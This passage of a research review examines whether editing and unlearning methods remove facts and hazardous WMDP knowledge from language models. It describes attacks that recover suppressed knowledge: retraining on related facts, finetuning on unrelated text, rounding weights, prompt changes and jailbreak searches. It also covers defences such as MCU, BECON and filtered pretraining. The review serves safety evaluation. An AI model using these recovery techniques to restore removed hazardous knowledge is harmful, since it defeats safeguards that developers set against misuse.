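Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT. Baser and colleagues repeated the mask experiment with AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The masked model's top prediction matched the original model's for between 64% and 83% of held-out facts. CoME includes an unlearning step, but its match rate was the highest of the four on GPT-2 XL, at 83%, and within the range of the others on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, so the step gave no clear protection. All four methods compute keys and values the way MEMIT does, so it isn't surprising that they have the same weakness.

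AlphaEdit does leave a fainter mark on the weights. Youssef and colleagues trained a model to predict the new answer directly from an edited matrix. On Llama 3 8B, it was right for 96% of ROME edits but only 3% of AlphaEdit edits. This would explain why reversing AlphaEdit takes hundreds or thousands of deleted pieces instead of a handful. Reversal also worked less often, even at the best settings. It restored the original next token for 81% of AlphaEdit edits on GPT-2 XL and 64% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 94.5% and 80% for ROME. But a fainter edit is also harder to separate from the rest of the matrix, so these lower rates don't show that AlphaEdit erases more. The learned prefixes that Baser and colleagues used don't depend on finding the edit in the weights, and they recovered slightly more old answers after AlphaEdit than after MEMIT.

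MEND edits, by contrast, were mostly concentrated in one piece per matrix. Deleting the largest piece of each edited matrix restored the original next token in more than 70% of cases on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

None of the reversal studies covers synthetic document finetuning, which can spread small changes over a very large number of weights. Such a model may have no dominant piece to delete, in which case a failed reversal would be weak evidence that the old fact was gone.

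## Checking whether removed knowledge returns after further training

Testers can't try every prompt, so they may miss one that brings out a deleted answer. Further training is a broader test because it adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction makes the wanted answers more probable, so the tester doesn't need to know what is blocking them. Real models also go through more training after an edit, since companies finetune them for new tasks and anyone can finetune an open-weight model.

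Some researchers have counted the training steps a model needs to relearn what it lost. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, so nobody can say how few steps would show that the knowledge was still there. In their own test, they question the model only on facts left out of the retraining.

### Training on some removed facts and testing others

The test has four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that give no clues about one another, and divide them into a disclosed set and a held-out set.
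2. Apply the removal method to both sets.
3. Finetune the treated model on the disclosed set.
4. Question it about the held-out set.

If the removal method only taught the model to avoid questions of this kind, training it to answer some of them should get it to answer the rest. This training can't help if the method erased the facts, because the facts it discloses contain no information about the others.

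Deeb and Roger built four datasets for this purpose.

| Dataset | Contents | What keeps the facts independent |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | The options are close together, such as 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 |
| MMLU | Exam questions from a general benchmark | Disclosed and held-out questions come from different subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity | A filter for overlapping questions left 785 of 3,260 |
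| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | The years are random |

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three removal methods. Gradient difference makes text about the facts to be removed less probable, while training the model on other text to preserve the rest of its knowledge. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the hidden states in some layers when the text concerns those facts. The third method, the closest to knowledge editing, trains the model on sentences that state wrong answers. Removal used plain sentences, but retraining and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157.

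On the three datasets of facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method. In these tests, removal lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by at most 5%. Stronger removal made little difference. On Years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing, but retraining still brought back most of the held-out dates.

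They also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then trained only the second half to suppress some of those birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The first half had not changed in the meantime, so the birthdays must have remained in the model.

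### Scoring the recovery

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as a ratio:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the treated model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The ratio makes recovery look larger than it is, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose a model scores 70% before removal, 30% after removal and 65% after retraining, and suppose that retraining the original model leaves it at 70%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives a fairer measure:

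corrected recovery = (accuracy − 25) / (70 − 25)

| Model | Accuracy | Raw ratio | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| After removal, before any retraining | 30% | 43% | 11% |
| After removal and retraining | 65% | 93% | 89% |

The treated model has "recovered" 43% by the raw ratio before anyone retrains it. The correction matters less when recovery is high. A raw rate of 88% would become 81% if the original model scored 70%, or 76% if it scored 50%, so most of the knowledge has still returned in either case.

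Retraining the original model as well is a useful precaution, because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. If it raised the original model's score from 70% to 75%, the corrected recovery in the example would be 80% instead of 89%. Even with this precaution, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better, because sampling error alone can reach about 5.5 percentage points with 157 held-out questions and two runs.

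### Does retraining reveal knowledge or teach it?

The test fails if the disclosed facts help a model to answer held-out questions whose answers it never learned. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that this happens with the TOFU benchmark. They finetuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. They attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. A researcher who ran the same test on an unlearned model could mistake such a gain for recovered knowledge.

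As with extraction attacks, the best baseline comes from a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger retrained such a model for Random Birthdays, and the highest accuracy they could reach was 31.2%. Using this baseline instead of 25% lowers the corrected recovery in the worked example only from 89% to 87%, while a baseline of 50% would lower it to 75%.

The other three datasets have no such control, because Llama had already learned those facts in pretraining. The 88% figure therefore depends on how well Deeb and Roger chose their questions. It's hard to see how exam questions in one subject could teach the answers in another, but general historical knowledge might help a little with dates.

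Feng and colleagues also found that recovery depends on how the model has to answer. After retraining on biology questions from WMDP, unlearned models regained their original accuracy when they chose a letter from A to D. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly after a method called negative preference optimisation (NPO). A model that can pick the right letter may be unable to explain the answer to someone who wants to misuse it. But if nobody could guess the answers, a model that picks the right letters far more often than chance must still be using information in its weights, so by the strict definition the removal has failed.

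A commenter on Roger's blog post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* objected that removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a "hole" whose shape would let the model recover the rest after a little training on related text. Roger replied that an attacker could exploit such a hole too. The formal definition supports his reply, since a hole whose shape reveals the missing answer still carries information about it. If the removed facts were random birthdays, a hole that was the same whatever the true date would not help anyone recover that date.

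### Facts that a model learned by finetuning

Removal clearly succeeded only on Random Birthdays. The recovery rate there was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but high after RMU. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a raw recovery rate of about 31%, so the first two methods came close to complete removal by this test.

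The difference may come from how the model learned the facts. Invented birthdays can't appear in pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger had to add them by finetuning. They suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, so the explanation is tentative. Roger wrote in a blog post that no method came close to halving accuracy on any dataset, but that result came from an earlier version of Random Birthdays, which accidentally gave some names more than one birth year.

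Invented facts may be easier to remove than the knowledge a developer wants gone, which complicates their use as a convenient control for extraction attacks. The TOFU benchmark has the same weakness. A method that succeeds on invented facts also needs to be tested on facts learned in pretraining.

A low recovery rate can also mean that the test was too weak. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The learning rate also matters. The two researchers defeated RepNoise, a method designed to resist finetuning, after searching many training settings. Recovery can still be low for real-world facts. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five topics brought back only 9 of 60 held-out answers.

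### Recovery from unrelated text

An attacker may not need to train on any of the removed facts to recover them. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used RMU and LLMU to remove hazardous knowledge from two chat models, then finetuned the models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. LLMU lowers the probability of the target text while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

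| Model and method | Original | After removal | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

The web text may have included some biology, and Doshi and Stickland did not try the same training on a model that lacked the knowledge. But they trained for only 1,000 steps, and 100 were usually enough. That is far too little general text to teach a model this much biology from scratch, let alone restore almost exactly its original score.

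The scores after removal were also below 25%, which is roughly what a model would get by guessing if it had merely forgotten the answers. These models often produced nonsense instead of choosing an option. Llama treated with LLMU was right on 59.4% of the questions it answered, so its overall score of 3.0% implies that it answered only about one in twenty. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the methods teach the model a filter that blocks answers. Training on ordinary text would probably undo such a filter, because it teaches the model to write normally again.

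Feng and colleagues cite an even smaller intervention by Łucki and colleagues. Training an RMU-treated model on five examples from outside the removed material raised its WMDP biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. After the correction for guessing, the model went from 12% to 95% of the original's score.

Researchers disagree about which training text best restores removed knowledge. *BLUR* (2025) reports that every harmless text tested recovered some of it, and that text overlapping more with the removed material recovered more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that a shared topic plays only a limited role and points to shared sentence structure instead. Both findings can hold if overlapping texts also tend to have similar sentence structure. Failing to recover knowledge with one kind of text is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge is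 gone.

### Recovery from lower numerical precision

Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which is called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can restore removed knowledge, even though simple rounding uses no training data and so can't teach the model anything. With unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed before rounding, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

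The explanation is that these methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the model. With N bits, rounding places weights on a grid with spacing

Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the spacing between rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change remains. When enough weights round to the same values as the original model's weights, the knowledge returns.

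One experiment removed the Harry Potter novels from a model finetuned on them. The scores in the table, out of 100, measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Finetuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with predictions on other text held close to the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
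| NPO, with the same constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with further training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

At full precision, two of the treated models looked almost exactly like the model that had not trained on the novels, but they reproduced most of the text again when rounded to 4 bits. The model treated with the last method barely exceeded that model, so rounding doesn't defeat every method. The first two are still the clearest cases of suppression in this section, because rounding could not have supplied the words.

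It is less clear whether rounding also restores the answers an edit replaced. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, rounded the weights of Llama 3 8B after MEMIT and other edits. The model then gave the new answers less reliably, with the steepest drop between 4 and 2 bits, but they did not measure whether the old answers returned.

### Do edits survive finetuning?

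Most studies of finetuning edited models have the same gap. They measure whether the model loses the new answer, which can happen without the old one coming back. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, with 254 configurations. They edited GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then finetuned them, mostly on commonsense reasoning questions. The table shows how often the new answer was the model's top choice for 1,000 edits from ZsRE. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

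| Method and model | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Most edits weaken with further training, but the amount varies too much for a single decay rate to be meaningful. Full finetuning hardly affected edits to GPT-J but wiped out most edits to Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores its edits in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, where finetuning can overwrite them without penalty.

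Some of the paper's other figures appear inconsistent. It reports that 25.3% of successful AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J failed after LoRA, in a setting where the success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0%. If both figures count whole edits, at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed. It also reports that finetuning only the edited layers of Llama 2 removed more edits than finetuning all layers, with 57.8% still successful compared with 90.6%. But the main results give a success rate of 49% to 57% for Llama 2 after all-layer finetuning with the same number of AlphaEdit edits, and list 90.6% for GPT-2 XL. The surprising difference may come from a mix-up between the two models.

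Cheng and colleagues examined examples by hand and found that common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to survive, while rarer ones such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear. The Darrieux edit survived finetuning in one configuration. In another, the edited model gave her mother tongue as "United States" and switched to "English" only after finetuning. The researchers think that other edits in the same batch had interfered with the Darrieux edit until finetuning erased them.

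### The new answer fading and the old one returning

Cheng and colleagues give three examples of edits that finetuning erased, and the model returned to its original answer in only one of them. Editing had changed its answer about the origin of an Indian television programme from India to Poland, and finetuning changed it back to India. In the "Philadelphia" example mentioned earlier, the answer after finetuning was "London", and in the third example the model repeated a name from the question.

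Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tracked the probabilities of the old and new answers during finetuning. They used ROME to edit 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and finetuned the model on general web text. The probability of the new answer started above 99% and fell quickly, but the old answer stayed improbable. Related words became more likely instead. For example, one edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from "Microsoft" to "Apple", and after two passes through the training data the model's top choices were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Google".

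Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the previous knowledge well. The example is weak, since the original model gave "Microsoft" a probability of only 26%, just ahead of "Nokia" at 20%. Wen and Zhang had also removed every text containing the old answers from the training data, which could have made those answers less likely, though this filtering can't be the whole explanation. They filtered out text about a set of unedited facts in the same way, and the model kept about 80% of those facts.

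The larger problem is that training on general web text doesn't specifically train a model to recall the facts an edit replaced. It can undo a filter that makes a model produce nonsense, as in Doshi and Stickland's experiment, but an edited model already writes fluently. Baser and colleagues trained a prefix that recovered most of the old predictions from edited models, including GPT-2 XL. An old answer that does not return during ordinary finetuning may therefore still be in the weights.

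Neither finetuning study used Deeb and Roger's design, which would train an edited model on the old answers to some edited facts and test it on the others. The learned prefix test is similar, but it adjusts only sixteen input vectors. A full retraining test of ROME or AlphaEdit would need facts learned in pretraining that can't be guessed, and an unedited model given the same training for comparison.

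## Methods meant to erase hazardous knowledge

An edit replaces one answer, but preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon requires removing a whole field of knowledge, which is spread over a very large number of statements. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, point out that removing even one concept, such as uranium, by editing would require finding and changing every relation involving it that the model has stored. Statements related to the removed ones easily survive. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods and found that treated models still gave reworded versions of the removed answers and kept the facts in their middle layers.

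Much of what would help an attacker also helps people who develop gene therapies or defend computer networks. A model may also be able to work out some of the removed material from what it keeps. For example, a model with no record of a bridge's load limit could still estimate it from mechanics.

The strict definition of erasure relies on two imagined worlds that differ only in the answer. This is a problem when a hazardous fact follows from ordinary chemistry, because a world in which the fact is false needs different chemistry. A procedure that leaves the chemistry in the model therefore can't completely hide the answer. When the target is a whole field, a developer can at best hope for a model that is no more capable in that field than one that never read the hazardous material.

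### What a WMDP score can and can't show

Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. An early version has 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public dataset. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or is part of something dangerous, and removed anything sensitive.

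They removed 122 biosecurity questions for that reason and used them as a private check. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that scores on the public questions reflect a model's more dangerous knowledge too, though the same people wrote both sets in the same format.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of an attack. Their claim about low scores holds for a model that never learned the material, but a model with a low score after unlearning may still have the knowledge in suppressed form, as the retraining results in the previous section showed.

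A model can score above chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore used two harder subsets. One contains the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer's text separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. Neither subset tests whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

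### Scrambling the hidden states

Li and colleagues released WMDP together with an unlearning method, first called CUT and now known as RMU. It needs text about the hazardous field but no questions or answers. Its loss has two parts:

loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over ordinary text

Here h is a token's hidden state at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same state in the original model, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push h, and α sets how strongly to protect other knowledge. The first part pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps those for other text where they were. Training changes only three layers. Instead of a random direction, the early version used the difference between the hidden states for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic.

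The early version lowered Zephyr 7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The damage was concentrated in subjects close to the target, with large losses on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles as ordinary text, which gave the method little information about which biology to keep. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

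The treated model was also tested for remaining knowledge. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its hidden states, did only slightly better than guessing on held-out WMDP questions at every layer. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi 34B to answer two test questions in under 50 steps, but the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems. Training changed three layers, and the layers before them produce exactly the same hidden states as in the original model. Unlearning therefore can't explain why a probe fails on those earlier layers, and the probe may be poor at detecting this kind of knowledge. As earlier sections described, a little training on unrelated text also brought RMU-treated models almost back to their original scores.

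In 2025, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight methods across three model families and found that RMU does resist simple changes to the prompt. ELM, which trains small added matrices to change what the model predicts about the target, was more vulnerable. Adding irrelevant Hindi text to the question raised accuracy after ELM to 57.3%. The study also found that the answers treated models wrote agreed closely with the probabilities they assigned, so a changed format generally wasn't masking their answers.

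### Redirecting them with one matrix

A model treated with RMU tends to write nonsense about the target. LUNAR (LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection) is designed to make the model say it doesn't know instead. It retrains a single MLP output matrix, the same kind that ROME edits, so that prompts about the target produce hidden states like those that lead the model to give that reply. The retraining is quick and does little harm to the model's fluency.

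The knowledge is still recoverable, though. After LUNAR was used to remove facts about invented legal contracts from Llama 2 7B, single replies were right only about 5% of the time, but sixteen replies included a right one for about 30% of questions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct replies then raised single-reply accuracy to 60%. The rewards gave the model some information about the true answers, but the model had to produce a correct answer before it could be rewarded. Most of the weight changes were in earlier layers, so the training bypassed the edited matrix rather than repairing it. LUNAR's change is also nearly rank-one, like a ROME edit, and cancelling its main direction restored every answer.

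### Erasing a concept from weights and embeddings

Gur-Arieh and colleagues try to take out the stored knowledge itself. Their method, PISCES, relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable topics. The method works in four steps:

1. Find features that mainly promote words related to the concept, and check them by hand.
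2. Break down the vectors that make up each MLP layer's output matrix into features.
3. In the vectors where the concept's features are strong, set those features to negative values.
4. Rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

They compared PISCES with two unlearning methods and two editing methods on eleven everyday concepts, such as Harry Potter, golf and guns. For retraining, they used text about each concept, after removing passages that contained the test answers. The scores below are percentages of each original model's score, so they can't be compared with raw WMDP accuracy.

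| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, after removal | Llama 3.1 8B, after retraining | Gemma 2 2B, after removal | Gemma 2 2B, after retraining | Gemma 2 2B, MMLU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 100.8 | 16.1 | 52.1 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 102.3 | 24.5 | 79.5 | 57.0 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 103.1 | 15.0 | 85.4 | 89.3 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 93.2 | 21.8 | 79.4 | 92.3 |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 51.5 | 97.2 |

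Knowledge editing did badly here. On Llama, AlphaEdit left almost three quarters of the original accuracy, and retraining restored everything that either editing method had removed. On Gemma, MEMIT's result looks as durable as PISCES's, but MEMIT also took away more than 40% of the model's MMLU score, so some of the knowledge may be missing because of general damage that retraining couldn't repair.

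PISCES was the most precise of the five, but more than half of the original score still came back. It also needs a good autoencoder for the model. It worked best for concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, the example closest to a hazardous field.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that some knowledge survives in a place these methods ignore. Before text reaches the first layer, the model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that already reflects some of the token's meaning. The embedding of "Hogwarts" probably points towards Harry Potter whatever happens in later layers. Their method, EMBER, writes each embedding as a sum of directions shared by small groups of tokens, and subtracts those that belong to the concept:

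new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the concept's directions in it)

Setting δ to 1 removes exactly the part the method found, though larger values often worked better. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary and is meant to be combined with another method. After EMBER and a companion method removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still answer a question about Prince Harry. But when the target was Valentine's Day, asking Llama for a "romantic" film sent it into a repetitive loop.

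Adding EMBER to RMU hardly changed Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on 18 concepts, which was 22.8% without EMBER and 22.2% with it. After retraining on passages about the concept, Llama scored 70% without EMBER and 47% with it, compared with 84.4% for the original model. Corrected for guessing, these scores represent 76% and 37% of the original knowledge. Combining EMBER with a method that removes similar directions from the MLP layers lowered accuracy after retraining to 35%, or 17% of the original knowledge after the same correction.

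This supports the idea that embeddings help knowledge return, but EMBER has practical limits. Its edits cover English tokens, so the same concept may still be accessible in another language. Some models, including Gemma, use one matrix for both reading and writing tokens, and EMBER changes only the reading copy. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights could use the other copy to undo the edit.

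### Editing and unlearning on the same facts

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared editing and unlearning more broadly. The researchers arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, from general concepts down to details such as dates, and changed facts at each level in 13 models. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, then categorised the failures on open-ended questions.

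| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remains | 20% | 35% |
| Related knowledge changes by mistake | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |
| Performance on unrelated tasks falls | 18% | 10% |

Editing tended to spread too far, while unlearning did not spread far enough. Either would be a problem for a developer who wants to remove everything dangerous in a hazardous field without affecting the science around it. However, Luo and colleagues also trained the unlearned models on the replacement facts, so both columns describe ways of replacing knowledge and provide little evidence about deletion. They did not run a retraining test.

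Some of their accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. They credit editing with reaching 25% accuracy from ten examples, against 16.7% for unlearning, but guessing would also give 25%. They also write in one place that editing spreads too far mainly from general concepts, and in another that it does so mainly at lower levels.

### Designing removal to withstand retraining

Two papers from 2026 treat retraining as the problem to solve. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, asked which parts of a hidden state unlearning changes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changed those. Retraining then reversed most of the change, often more than 90% of it. Their simplified theory predicts

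share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−a σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. Suppose retraining recovers 95% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining would recover only 3%.

Their method, MCU, removes the dominant directions from the hidden states before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to change the model along other directions. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.0% on WMDP biology. After unlearning and retraining, it scored 49.8% with RMU and 26.4% with the best combination of methods, which is close to chance. On cybersecurity, the corresponding scores were 57.6%, 54.6% and 31.6%.

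Deeb and Roger found far more recovery in 2024, but most of the improvement since then came from techniques other than MCU. The best combination starts with MLP Breaking, which makes MLP outputs on the target text as different as possible from the originals. Adding CIR, which filters dominant directions out of each training update, reduced the biology score after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%, and adding MCU lowered it by another 3.3 points. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the score by only 1.1 points.

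RMU also looks unusually harmful in this comparison. It cut MMLU from 65.1% to 45.5%, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues found almost no loss on a chat version of the same model, so better settings might have made it a stronger competitor. The near-chance score of 26% may mean that the model has trouble processing this kind of text at all. A model that had never learned the biology could probably still score higher by picking up shortcuts from practice questions, such as choosing the longest answer, unless the filtered questions no longer had such shortcuts.

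The formula predicts that an attacker who trains a hundred times longer would also recover the change along the minor direction. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice, because updates from different examples cancel out along minor directions. That is plausible, but their main experiments retrain on at most a few hundred questions.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, instead include a simulated attack in the training. At each step, their method, BECON, calculates a small move in the direction that an attacker's training would take, and penalises the resulting improvement:

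penalty = L(θ) − L(θ − ρ g/‖g‖) ≈ ρ ‖g‖

L is the model's loss on the harmful data, θ is its weights, g is the gradient of L, and ρ is the length of the simulated step. When the penalty is small, the gradient is small, so an attacker starts on a plateau where each training step barely lowers the loss. A second part of the objective makes the loss much more curved in some directions than in others, which also slows training.

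Nguyen and colleagues combined BECON with NPO to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B. After retraining on 60 samples, the model scored about 36% on WMDP biology, compared with 63% for NPO alone, but 60 samples is a very small attack. In a separate test on harmful requests, where the attacker could train for longer, a BECON-treated Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies 1% of the time after five passes through the data and 52.5% after a hundred. Two older defences ended at about 55%. They say that BECON slows harmful finetuning but doesn't prevent it.

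### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A model never trained on text about a hazardous field should have no knowledge of it to erase. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using filtered data for some of the models. Their filters use a keyword list to flag documents that might be relevant. The strict filter removes all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents, while a looser one sends some of them to a small classifier that can approve them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

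On WMDP questions that score each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss on unrelated tasks. The next attack used 10,000 steps of finetuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, much more than the attacks above. The filtered models resisted it better than models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, trains a model to scramble its hidden states on harmful text. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

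The scientific text used in the attack contained the missing knowledge, so the attack could teach a model new material as well as restore knowledge it already had. Any model trained on such text will eventually learn the material. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps isn't a lot in absolute terms, and suspect that an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing power.

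Filtering also did not stop models from making good use of a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood finetuning followed by a prompt that supplied the information.

One experiment by O'Brien and colleagues resembled knowledge editing applied to a whole field. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information, once subtly and once drastically, and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining, an approach similar to synthetic document finetuning. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real material during an attack, but it often raised their WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the style of biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also think that rewriting documents one by one gave the models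 no consistent false account to learn.

### How the results compare

Only the two rows marked † come from the same experiment. The figures marked * are percentages of the original model's score, and all other scores are raw accuracy. In every row the attacker can change the weights.

| Method | Target | Attacker trains with | Before removal | After removal | After retraining | Cost to other abilities |
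|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU † | WMDP biology | Other WMDP questions | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | MMLU down 19.6 points |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU † | WMDP biology | Other WMDP questions | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | MMLU down 0.6 points |
| NPO and BECON | WMDP biology | 60 samples of the removed text | – | About 26% | About 36% | – |
| RMU and EMBER | 18 everyday concepts | Passages about the concept | 84.4% | 22.2% | 47% | MMLU down 3 points |
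| PISCES | 11 everyday concepts | Passages without the answers | 100%* | 7.7%* | 65.4%* | MMLU down 0.6%* |
| LUNAR | Invented contracts | Rewards for right answers | – | About 5% | 60% | Little loss of fluency |
| Filtered pretraining | Biology | 300 million tokens of papers | Never learned | Chance, without options shown | Resisted 10,000 steps | None observed |

MCU's combination ranks first in the "after retraining" column among the methods for existing models, but it faced a weaker attacker than the filtered models did. LUNAR's attacker used the true answers. The results here don't show that PISCES and EMBER can remove a hazardous field, since a concept like Harry Potter has distinctive names that an edit can target.

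### Better methods or different training data?

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed unlearning research up to the middle of 2026. They argue that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, meaning a model equivalent to one trained without the material, and conclude that no family of methods they reviewed achieves it. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that training after pretraining rarely changes a model's internal knowledge deeply enough to stop finetuning from bringing it back. They recommend filtering training data as one layer of defence among several.

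Others see erasure as a technical problem that better methods can solve. Xiao and colleagues identified a specific reason why removed knowledge returns, and Suslik and colleagues found a part of the model that earlier methods had overlooked. In both cases, addressing the problem reduced recovery. Erasure also has a practical advantage over filtering, which can't help with a model that already exists or a danger that nobody recognised before training. Li and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private can repeat the unlearning after a customer has finetuned the model.

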